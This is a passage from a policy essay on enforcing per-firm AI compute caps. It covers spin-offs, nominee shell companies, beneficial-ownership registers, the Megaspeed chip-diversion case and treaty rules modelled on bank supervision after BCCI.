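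The fourth clause is a safe harbor, so that a developer can sell part of its business without waiting two years. A transfer would qualify if:

- the new owner bears the gains and losses and did not get its money from the developer;
- the developer has no right to take the chips or the company back;
- the developer buys no more than a fifth of what the company produces with the chips; and
- the two share no managers, researchers or unreleased weights.

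MS Holding would have failed the first two conditions. A broker that pays cash for a developer's old chips would easily meet all of them and should need only a short declaration. The developer would have to prove that it meets the conditions.

Penalties also have to be much larger than in merger law. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s rent for $4.8 million a day. The HSR Act's maximum penalty is $53,088 a day for each party, and the record penalty of $12 million equals two and a half days' rent. A compute penalty should therefore rise with the number of excess chips and the days of use, at several times the market rent. The regulator could also take back the excess compute by lowering the developer's cap afterward. A developer that deliberately used 50,000 chips over its cap for 100 days could have its cap lowered by 25,000 chips for the next 200 days.

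### A spin-off that keeps serving its former parent

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, exactly its cap. It moves the team that produces training data into a new company, along with 40,000 of the chips, and gives all the new company's shares to its own shareholders. It signs a five-year contract to buy 90 percent of the data the new company produces. It then orders 40,000 new chips.

The rules proposed so far might miss this. The developer owns nothing in the company, so the ownership test and the presumption for minority stakes do not apply. The company schedules its own chips, so it counts as their user and they count toward its cap. The rule on training a model for someone else does not clearly cover selling finished data. The developer could therefore have 100,000 chips again, plus nearly all the output of another 40,000.

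Under the notice clause, the regulator would see the spin-off, the contract and the chip order before any of them took effect. It could ask, as the Commission did about Canon, whether the developer would have given up the team without the contract. The safe harbor would not apply, because the developer buys far more than a fifth of the output. Under the look-back clause, the 40,000 chips would still count toward the developer's total. Together with the 60,000 it still has, they would put the developer at the cap, so it could not take delivery of the new chips.

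The developer could wait out the two years and then order the chips, with three years left on the contract. To prevent this, the two years should start only when the company meets the conditions for a real divestment. The regulator could also issue a direction based on the 90 percent of revenue that comes from the developer and the shared purpose of the work. A rule that depended on intent would be harder to use, because the developer could say that the new company needs its own shares to attract staff and investors, and that may well be true.

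If the company instead sold its data to 12 customers, with the developer buying 15 percent and sharing no staff or weights with the company, the 40,000 chips would immediately stop counting toward the developer's cap. The developer could then replace them, bringing the two companies' combined use to 140,000 chips. A per-firm cap allows this when the companies really are separate.

Many honest spin-offs will fall between these cases, because a new company often depends on its former parent until it finds other customers. For the first year, the regulator could count the spin-off's chips toward the parent's cap only in proportion to the share of output the parent buys. If the parent bought half, 20,000 of the 40,000 chips would count. The parent might try to hide some of its purchases by ordering through a company that seems unrelated, so the regulator would also need to know who owns the other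 customers.

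## Finding the owners behind shell companies

A regulator can test for common ownership or control only through links it can see. Suppose a developer already at a cap of 100,000 chips pays a lawyer to form a company abroad and asks an acquaintance to sign as its owner. The developer lends the company $1.9 billion, enough for about 60,000 H100s, and runs its own jobs on those chips. The rules proposed so far would count the chips toward the developer's cap, but the filings show an unrelated company well under the limit, so the regulator has no reason to look further.

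A shell company's owner can hide by using a nominee, such as an acquaintance, who holds shares or an office on the owner's behalf. Beneficial-ownership laws are meant to expose nominees by requiring companies to name the people who really own or control them. Governments wrote these laws mainly to fight money laundering.

### What companies have to disclose

The international standard is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. It requires countries to give their authorities quick access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who owns each company. Since a revision in 2022, companies must keep this information, and a public authority must hold it too unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. Countries must also ban nominees, license them or make them disclose whom they act for.

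The EU's 2024 Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, treats anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or controls it by other means, as a beneficial owner. For chains of companies, the regulation calculates indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes at each level, and it adds a rule about control.

Suppose a person owns 60 percent of company B, which owns 30 percent of company C. Multiplying the two stakes gives only 18 percent, but the person counts as a beneficial owner of C because they control B, and B's stake in C is above the 25 percent threshold. A disclosure threshold can be lower than the 50 percent cutoff for grouping companies because its purpose is to show the regulator which owners might matter.

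Since 2016, British companies have had to tell the company registry, Companies House, about anyone who has more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or has significant influence. Anyone can search the register for free. For years Companies House published what companies sent without checking it. A 2023 law let it question and reject filings, and in November 2025 it began requiring new directors and owners to verify their identity. The identity check keeps out invented people, but a nominee with a genuine passport would pass it.

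In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to make most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. If a developer put 60,000 chips in a Delaware company, no federal ownership register would list the developer as the owner. A US compute cap therefore needs its own rule requiring companies to disclose their owners.

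### Five owners with 20 percent each

A developer can keep its name out of a register by spreading the shares among several nominees. Britain's register lists people who hold more than 25 percent of a company, so four nominees with exactly 25 percent each would stay off it. The EU threshold is 25 percent or more, so the developer would need a fifth nominee, with each holding 20 percent. Lowering that threshold to 10 percent would raise the minimum to 11 nominees, and lowering it to 5 percent would raise it to 21.

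A developer cannot legally hide its ownership of a company by dividing the shares among nominees. Their shares count as the developer's, so the company should declare one owner with 100 percent. But an official who reads the filing sees several small investors and nothing to show that they are nominees. When nobody reaches the ownership threshold for reporting, EU rules have the company report its senior managers instead, so the entry can look complete without naming an owner.

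A compute regulator could ask each firm to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it and to say where the money for each stake came from. If five people each bought $100 million of shares with a loan from the same lender, the regulator would see the shared lender even though each person holds only 20 percent. The owners could lie about the loans, but bank records could prove that they lied.

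### How easily people can buy an anonymous company

The best evidence on how these rules work in practice comes from an experiment described in *Global Shell Games*. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They varied the emails at random. The ordinary version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption. Other versions mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, offered extra money for confidentiality, or suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing.

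These are the results for the main versions, as percentages of the emails sent:

| Email | No ID required | Some ID | Certified photo ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, international | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Mentioned penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offered extra money | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
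| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary, United States | 11.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 72.6 |

Firms refused the customer who looked corrupt slightly less often than the ordinary one. More firms ignored the risky emails than the ordinary ones, but when the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had never answered, the vast majority ignored that too. Offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified identification, but it did not increase the share that asked for no identification at all.

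Across all versions of the email, 22 percent of the firms that replied asked for no identification. In the international sample, a customer had to write to about 12 firms to find one that would set up an anonymous company, so a developer that wanted four would have to send about 48 emails. Firms in tax havens were much better at asking for identification than firms in rich countries, and several countries that license and inspect these firms had nearly perfect records.

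*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent of all emails, but offers that required no identification also rose, from 8.7 to 10 percent. Among firms that replied, the share requiring no identification rose from 22 to about 26 percent. The results show no improvement after a decade of stricter laws, though the researchers call the comparison tentative because they searched for firms differently and the industry had changed.

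They also compared each country's laws with how its firms had behaved in the first round. Countries with stricter laws did better, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. The United States was the most important case of firms doing worse than expected from the country's laws.

There is less evidence on the registers themselves. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found a "Mr XXXXXX" and a "Mr Jesus Christ," resident in "Heaven," in the British register. Companies House therefore accepted obviously false entries before it began verifying identities. These examples don't give an error rate, and a plausible false name would be much harder to notice.

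Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks also responded little to the risk a customer posed or the reward it offered, perhaps because they follow fixed routines. Banks may therefore be a weak second check, even though a shell company needs an account to buy anything.

The researchers collected offers but didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. The experiments are also a limited guide to compute, because a money launderer's shell may need little more than a bank account, while one with 60,000 chips needs a supplier, a building, technicians and about as much electricity as a small city. There are far fewer chip suppliers and large data centers than company-formation firms, so a regulator could license and inspect them, much as the most successful countries do with company-formation firms.

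### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China, shows what public records can and cannot reveal about ownership. In March 2023, the Chinese gaming group 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business*. The buyer's name included Alice Huang's Chinese name. The subsidiary was renamed Megaspeed, and Huang joined its board.

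That November, Megaspeed was sold to Swiftdata, a Singapore company about a month old. Thairath, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner four days after the sale. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) found the same two people listed as the only officers of both companies. A Chinese-language report in The Business Times (2026) says that reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company.

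Corporate records also connect Megaspeed to Alibaba. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). One of Apex's directors has also been a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company since 2016. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that Alibaba rented computing from Megaspeed, a kind of deal that Washington allowed for years.

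The more serious claims remain allegations. The investment firm Culper Research suggested that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips, but Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall. According to a summary on Ben's Bites, Bloomberg's sources said that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers. The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at another site.

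On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The article found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed, although the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Singapore is still investigating the company but released Alice Huang because, its prime minister said, it had "no basis for further prosecution." Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, though a ministry there is still checking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

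Megaspeed denies all wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its chips. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is "erroneous." Another company on the list, MSFusion, said in November 2026 that it had no equity links with Megaspeed, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. But Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show MSFusion as a subsidiary. Both could be true if the shares changed hands between those dates, so a regulator needs dated ownership records as well as current ones.

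Under the compute cap proposed here, the regulator could count the chips Alibaba rented toward Alibaba's total without determining who owns Megaspeed. Hidden ownership would matter for the remaining chips, such as idle ones and those whose user nobody can identify. The pledge to Apex would not settle who owns Megaspeed, because lenders and large customers often ask for collateral.

### Other chip cases

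Some sales go through affiliates whose ownership is known. A New York Times investigation of Megaspeed also involved Aivres, a California arm of the Chinese technology company Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023, but neither the listing nor the suspended Affiliates Rule automatically covers an American subsidiary. A press report does not prove that Aivres broke any law. If a cap covered domestic companies, Aivres's known ownership would be enough to place it in Inspur's group.

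Prosecutors allege concealment in other cases. In March 2026 they charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, Yih-Shyan Liaw, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that the case does not name Supermicro itself. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a case unrelated to Megaspeed. Prosecutors there say two of the companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions, or about 22 per transaction. A regulator that looked only at single large orders could miss purchases like these, so sales records should show each buyer's total orders over time.

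CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) points out that buyers keep moving to new intermediaries, so blacklisting shell companies is not enough. The regulator also needs ways to recognize a new company's links before anyone has reported it.

### Signs of an undeclared link

Several kinds of evidence can suggest that two companies belong together, but each also has innocent explanations:

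| Sign | What it may show | Why it is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| The same directors or secretary | One owner gives both companies instructions | Professional officers serve many unrelated clients |
| The same address, or an empty office | The company has no staff or business of its own | Formation firms rent one address to many companies |
| A loan, guarantee or pledge | The lender carries an owner's risk | Banks and suppliers ask for the same security |
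| The same staff or network administrators | One team can use both companies' chips | Contractors run systems for competitors |
| Trade almost entirely with each other | They are parts of one business | A new company may have only one customer |
| More chips than the company could afford | Somebody else paid | Suppliers give credit and customers pay in advance |

A regulator enforcing a compute cap should look most closely at network administrators, because their accounts show who can start and stop jobs. If the same three people can schedule work at two supposedly unrelated companies, the regulator should ask whose instructions they follow. A contractor who works for both can answer with separate contracts and logs showing that each client's own staff choose the jobs.

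Shared officers and owners can also reveal links between companies that a new name hides. The Atlantic Council recommends tracking when officers and owners of restricted companies appear at new ones. Alice Huang owned a Hong Kong company that sold networking equipment while she was a senior figure at Megaspeed. Of 105 trade entries for that company, 100 list Megaspeed's Indonesian or Malaysian subsidiary as the buyer. An accounting professor told The Straits Times that such deals are not inherently illegal, but the parties should disclose them and use market prices.

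One sign is weak evidence when hidden links are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of large chip buyers secretly belong to a developer, and that a certain sign appears at 90 percent of them and at 10 percent of honest buyers. A buyer that shows the sign then has a chance of only about 16 percent of belonging to a developer:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16

A second sign with the same rates would raise the chance to about 62 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. A shared secretary and a shared address often come from the same formation firm, so they should count as one sign. The regulator learns more from a shared secretary combined with a guarantee from the developer.

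### Checking declarations against chips, power and money

The regulator can also compare a company's declarations with records kept by others, such as its chip suppliers. If suppliers report selling 60,000 chips to a company that declares 45,000 in use and 5,000 resold, 10,000 are unaccounted for. The company may have diverted them, or they may be broken, in a warehouse or on a ship. The gap is enough to justify an inspection and a request for serial numbers.

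Officials can use a site's electricity use to estimate roughly how many chips it is running. If each H100, with its share of servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, then 20,000 of them need 28 megawatts. A site that declares 20,000 chips and steadily draws 84 megawatts could be running 60,000. The extra power could also be due to less efficient cooling, newer chips that use more power, or other customers' servers. Electricity use also doesn't identify who is using the chips. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose both their chip imports and their power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Officials could then compare the two.

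A company's accounts can show that it did not pay for its own chips. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, Thairath reports. Its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times, while its cash flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investments that year. Someone else must have financed most of the growth, but that could have been suppliers who let Megaspeed pay later or customers who paid early.

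Investigators can also compare a company's revenue with its hardware. Megaspeed's 2024 revenue of $294 million equals a year's rent on about 16,800 H100s at $2 an hour each. At about $31,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy around 96,000. The gap may mean that many chips arrived late in the year, that some of the assets were not chips, or that a related company used chips without paying full rent. Delivery dates and cloud contracts would show which explanation is right.

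Rental contracts should match what both parties declare. If a company reports renting 30,000 chips to a laboratory, the laboratory's entry in the rental register should show the same number, and its accounts should show the payments. Two related companies could still forge matching contracts, so inspectors should check some of them against the job records on the machines.

### When silence should count against a company

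Sometimes a company will refuse to name its owners, or ownership records will lead only to a nominee abroad. If the regulator had to prove who the owner was before it could act, companies with the best-hidden owners would benefit most. BIS already makes sellers resolve unanswered questions about a data center's customers. While announcing new listings, it also warned foreign companies that "dilatory or evasive conduct" during its checks on exported goods will have consequences.

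A company that doesn't say who owns it should first lose the right to get more chips. Any company with compute above 1 percent of the cap could have 30 days to name its owners and the people who financed its hardware. If it didn't, suppliers and cloud providers would have to stop selling or renting it more compute. The regulator could impose this freeze without knowing who the owner was, and an honest company could end it by answering. The 1 percent threshold and 30-day deadline are judgment calls, but they would spare small firms and allow time to collect documents.

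The regulator needs more evidence before counting the silent company's existing chips toward a particular developer's cap, because silence does not show which developer is behind the company. Otherwise, an unrelated company's refusal to answer could use up a developer's cap. The regulator should have at least two independent signs that point to the same developer, such as a guarantee and shared administrators, and should then give both companies a chance to respond. If the silent company still gives no explanation, the regulator could count its chips toward the developer's cap until either company produces records that disprove the link.

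A fine or a criminal charge should require stronger evidence. An executive under criminal investigation may have a right not to answer questions, and prosecutors should have to prove that somebody lied. BIS could put Megaspeed on the Entity List because it saw a significant risk, but a risk does not establish that one company owns another.

Silence should also count against a company only if it had a duty to answer and was able to. Megaspeed's failure to answer several journalists' questions proves nothing, because it did not owe them an answer. It says it cooperated with BIS inspections. A company may be unable to find out who is behind one of its shareholders. British law lets a company freeze the shares of an investor who ignores its questions, and a compute regulator could require the company to use this power before blaming it. If a foreign privacy law forbids naming the owner, the freeze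 on new chips should stay but the company should not be fined, and the regulator would have to ask the other country's authorities for the name.

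## Applying one limit to a group that spans several countries

Even when a regulator knows who owns a group, it may be able to count only the chips in its own country. Suppose five countries sign a treaty that caps each firm at 100,000 chips, and a developer puts 80,000 in each country through local subsidiaries. If each government counts only the chips on its own territory, all five will find the developer under the limit, although it has 400,000 chips in total. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed something similar, because a national validated end user would have received a separate allocation in each country where BIS approved it.

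Each government could instead count the group's chips worldwide, but it would need information from abroad that it has no power to demand. Bank supervisors have faced this problem for decades. According to the Open Risk Manual, the Basel Committee said in 1979 that supervisors could not be sure a bank was sound unless they could examine its business worldwide. The collapse of one bank in 1991 showed that they were still far from able to do this.

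### How BCCI avoided having a home supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had about a million depositors, but no supervisor was responsible for the whole bank. *The Regulators*, part of a US Senate report on BCCI, explains why. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while managers ran most of the business from London. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did no banking there. The Caymans did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank, so it left supervision to Luxembourg and the Caymans. The two main banks also had different auditors.

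As early as the 1970s, John Heimann, New York State's chief bank regulator, stopped a man with little money of his own from buying a New York bank on BCCI's behalf, because nobody could determine BCCI's true finances. BCCI later secretly bought American banks through other front men. In 1988 supervisors from four European countries formed a "college" to coordinate their work, but each still supervised only its own part of the group.

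By spring 1990, the auditor Price Waterhouse had told the Bank of England about heavy losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI operating with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government had become the majority owner. The Bank of England also withheld information that the Federal Reserve had requested, which delayed a full US investigation by about eight months, and let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, out of reach of British and American investigators.

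In early 1991, the Bank of England tentatively agreed to let BCCI reorganize as three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. It dropped the plan in June, when Price Waterhouse reported that it could not tell how far the fraud at BCCI went. By then, a New York prosecutor was also close to charging BCCI. Regulators closed BCCI on July 5.

### What bank supervisors changed

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules for a bank's home country and the host countries where it wants to operate:

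1. A capable home authority must supervise the whole group. It must be able to check the group's worldwide figures and to block corporate structures that hinder supervision.
2. A bank needs consent from both the home and the host authority before it opens in a new country.
3. The home authority must have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it can keep the bank out. It can also admit the bank with restrictions, but must then supervise the local business itself.

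An authority that does not object to the usual division of work accepts responsibility for its share. Under these standards, Britain could have refused BCCI without proving fraud, because Luxembourg was not supervising the group.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a US law-journal article, argued that the standards changed little and left gaps that banks could use. It was published too early to judge the results, but the standards did depend on each country putting them into practice. Congress had already adopted a similar rule in 1991, requiring foreign banks that wanted to open US offices to show that a home authority supervised the whole group. A 1995 EU directive required a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, which would have ruled out BCCI's split between Luxembourg and London.

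The EU later found a way to supervise part of a foreign group without relying on its home authority. Under a 2019 directive, a non-EU group with at least two banks or investment firms in the EU and €40 billion of assets there must normally put those firms under one EU parent company. Suppose a group has €25 billion in a German subsidiary, €10 billion in an Irish one and €8 billion in a French branch. The total is €43 billion, so the group has to put the two subsidiaries under a common EU parent. The branch can stay outside that company, but its assets still count toward the threshold. The US rule excludes branch assets from its threshold, which led foreign banks to move assets into branches.

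### Headquarters tests in US chip controls

US chip controls apply to a group across borders based on where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The license requirement of November 2023 works this way. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it into a new worldwide license requirement in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, exporters could not be sure that the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did.

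For about a year, exporters could therefore have concluded that they were free to sell advanced chips to, for example, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of chips, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number is unclear. BIS also let bona fide data center operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice." Like the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, this episode is a reason to write the test for foreign subsidiaries into the cap itself.

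The location of a company's headquarters can also exempt it from a restriction. The Remote Access Rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. If two neighboring data centers in Malaysia had the same chips and customers, only one might need a license. Conversely, according to Holland & Knight, chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" designers, which makes it harder for factories to ship their chips.

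Companies therefore have reasons to move their headquarters, and the May guidance does not define that term. It could mean the place where a company is registered, where its executives work or where its controlling owner is. For BCCI in early 1990, these were Luxembourg, London and Abu Dhabi, respectively.

### When a company moves its headquarters

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows how hard it can be to say which country a company belongs to. According to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), Manus closed its offices in China in July 2025, a few months after an American venture firm led a $75 million investment. It moved to Singapore, and its parent company re-incorporated there. The move got around US limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

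Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the deal, although Manus was by then a Singapore company. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that Manus's founders and earlier backers bought the shares back, and that Tencent became the largest outside investor. Manus has since begun hiring a team to build products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026). But in October, Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) still described the company as based in Singapore.

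The dispute was about investment and technology transfer. Manus doesn't train its own base models, and nobody in these reports accuses it of evading chip controls. But a headquarters test would still be hard to apply to it, because it is registered in Singapore while its founders' history and largest outside investor point to China. A Chinese lawyer quoted by Reuters expects regulators to look beyond the place of incorporation to factors such as where the core research happens and the founders' nationality. The location of research is useful evidence of who directs a company's chips, but the founders' nationality is not, and a compute treaty should ignore it.

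Under a worldwide cap, moving the headquarters should not change a group's total. It should affect only which government does the counting.

### Who pays for a breach

A subsidiary that exceeds the cap may lease its chips and own almost nothing, so a regulator that could fine only the subsidiary might collect very little.

EU competition law holds the whole business responsible for violations by its subsidiaries. In 2004 the European Commission fined the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel and several subsidiaries about €21 million for fixing prices of an animal-feed vitamin. Akzo Nobel argued that the subsidiaries had set their own commercial policy. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent directs it unless the parent proves otherwise, which is difficult.

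The EU courts have also applied the presumption to parents with almost all the shares. In 2021 they upheld its use against Goldman Sachs, which had controlled all the votes in a cable maker without owning all its capital. For smaller stakes, the Commission has to show that the parent actually influenced the company. A compute cap could presume that any parent that meets the bright lines for a group is liable. It could give the parent the same chance to rebut, because an owner that doesn't direct the company should not have to pay for its breach.

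The maximum fine also depends on the group. In EU cartel cases, it is 10 percent of the whole undertaking's worldwide turnover in the previous year. If a subsidiary has a turnover of €100 million and its group has a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €5 billion instead of €10 million.

However, a compute treaty should not copy the 10 percent ceiling on fines, because an AI developer can have many chips and little revenue. A developer with $1 billion in sales would face a fine of at most $100 million, while 100,000 H100s above its compute limit would cost about $1.75 billion a year to rent. The penalty proposed earlier, several times the market rent of the excess chips, should apply even when it exceeds 10 percent of turnover.

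Collecting the fine can also be difficult if the parent is abroad. In Sumal (2021), the Court of Justice held that a truck buyer could seek damages from a Spanish subsidiary for its German parent's part in a cartel, if the two formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business was connected to the breach. A treaty could similarly let any member state collect a group's fine from a local AI subsidiary.

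Fines leave the extra chips with the group. EU merger law lets the Commission order a company to sell shares or assets it acquired in a forbidden deal, and a compute regulator would need a similar power. China's order that Meta sell Manus shows that a government can force the sale of a company registered elsewhere. But China also barred two Manus founders from leaving the country, and a treaty should rule out that kind of pressure. Chinese regulators blocked new investors from joining the buyback because they wanted to restore the original ownership, whereas a compute regulator would want a buyer unrelated to the group.

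The treaty also has to specify which country loses chips when a group exceeds the cap. Suppose a group has 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another, which puts it 25,000 over the cap. Each government may want the other to bear the cut. The treaty could give the group 30 days to choose which chips to give up. If the group didn't choose, each country would have to cut the group's chips there by 20 percent, or 15,000 and 10,000 chips respectively.

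### One lead state and one declaration

The treaty should assign each group one lead state to count all of the group's chips worldwide. The lead state should normally be the country where the executives who allocate the group's compute are based, because the staff and records that a regulator needs are usually there. If those executives are based in several countries, the lead could be the member state where the group has the most chips. The group should not choose its own lead state, because it could pick the most lenient one.

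If the executives move, the old lead state should stay responsible until the new one has accepted the role in writing and received the records. The Bank of England let BCCI's records go to Abu Dhabi without securing investigators' access to them.

Each group would file one consolidated declaration, listing every entity in the group and the chips it owns, operates and uses in each country. The countries that host the chips would check the figures for their own territory. For example:

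| Host country | Chips the group declares | Chips the host counts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| C | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | 115,000 |

If Country C checked only that its own count was below 100,000, it would find nothing wrong. Once it reports its count to the lead state, the lead state can see that the group is 15,000 over the cap. All host countries should count on the same day, and chips in transit should count toward the group that ships them. Otherwise a group could keep chips from being counted by moving them between inspections.

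Rented chips may be in a different country from their user. If a group's French subsidiary rents 20,000 chips in Brazil, Brazil should report the chips because it can inspect the data center, and France should confirm who the tenant is.

States must be required to exchange data by a deadline. In 1992 the Basel Committee asked bank supervisors only for their "best efforts" and left most information-sharing to case-by-case decisions. *The supervision of cross-border banking*, a 1996 follow-up report from the Bank for International Settlements, added standard procedures for cross-border inspections. A compute treaty could give host states 30 days to answer the lead state and bar them from using secrecy laws to refuse. Host states should also share the information in their ownership registers.

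### State-owned firms with the same owner

A government may hold majority stakes in several competing companies. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, for example, have the same state owner. Under a 50 percent ownership test, all three would share one cap with every other company in which the Chinese state holds a majority.

If all the companies a government owns counted as one group, they would share a single allowance, while private companies in other countries would each get their own. Governments with large state sectors would probably reject a treaty with that rule. But if every state-owned company had its own cap, a government could set up ten laboratories and let them share their results.

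Existing rules differ on whether to group companies controlled by the same government. International bank rules don't require a bank to treat two borrowers as connected just because the same government controls both. In merger cases, the European Commission asks whether a state-owned company makes its commercial decisions independently. In 2016 it reviewed a plan by the French energy company EDF and China General Nuclear to build nuclear plants in Britain. It concluded that the Chinese company was not independent of the agency that holds the state's shares, so it added the revenue of the agency's other energy companies to the Chinese company's own. The Chinese company's EU sales alone would have been too small to bring the deal under EU review.

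The Commission's question is better for compute because it concerns who makes the decisions. The treaty could presume that companies with the same state owner are one group, but let a company leave the group by meeting the independence conditions proposed for minority investors. This would be an exception to the rule that majority owners can't use those conditions. It would be risky because a government can replace managers or merge companies whenever it likes. In 2015, for example, China swapped the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom.

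The exception should therefore end as soon as two of the companies share unreleased weights or take common instructions about training. Inspectors from other member states should decide whether the companies qualify, rather than the government that owns them, even if that government is also their lead state. The treaty also has to specify whether the limit covers chips used by ministries and armed forces, since a state-owned developer could otherwise move its work to those chips.

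### Parents outside the treaty

If a group's parent is in a country that has not signed the treaty, no lead state can demand its worldwide records. Under the Basel standards, a host country could admit a bank in this position and supervise its local business separately. Separate supervision would not work for a compute cap, because a group with 70,000 chips in each of three member states would pass three separate checks.

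The members should instead count all the group's chips on their territory together, 210,000 in this case, and make the member with the most chips the substitute lead state. They could also require the group to put its subsidiaries in member states under one local parent, as in EU banking law. That parent would file the declaration and be liable for fines.

If a group is based outside the member states, its chips at home should count toward the limit too. Under a limit of 100,000 chips, a group with 80,000 at home could use only 20,000 in all the member states combined. It would have to let inspectors check the home figure, and if it refused, members should stop supplying or renting more chips to it. Chip suppliers' records would help to estimate how many chips it already has, as long as the main suppliers are in member states. If the group's home country made its own advanced chips, members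 could limit the group only on their own territory.

These rules would also give developers less reason to move their headquarters out of the treaty area, because they would still need the members' permission to use chips inside it.

### Sovereignty and trade secrets

A host country may object that a foreign government should not decide how many chips can run on its territory. But it would have agreed to one limit per group by signing the treaty, and its own inspectors would still count the chips there. It could also set a stricter limit for its own territory. Bank supervisors have divided responsibility between home and host countries in a similar way since the 1990s.

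Banking is an easier case than AI compute, though. A host country's supervisor has a reason to look closely at a bank, since local depositors may lose money if it fails. With AI compute, the host has a reason to undercount chips because extra chips bring investment and tax revenue. Comparing host reports with suppliers' records would make undercounting harder to hide.

The lead state may also protect its own company. The Bank of England tried to save BCCI even after learning of fraud, mainly to avoid embarrassing losses. A government whose military or economy depends on a leading AI developer would have more reason to ignore the developer's violations. The treaty could let any country that hosts more than a tenth of a group's chips demand an independent recount. But many leading developers are American, so other members would depend heavily on US cooperation. No accounting rule can force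 a powerful country to let inspectors in.

Developers will worry that a consolidated declaration would show foreign governments where they are building and how fast they are growing. A government might pass this information to its own companies. Only the lead state, usually the developer's home country, should therefore hold the full declaration. Each host country would see only the chips on its territory and whether the whole group was within the cap.

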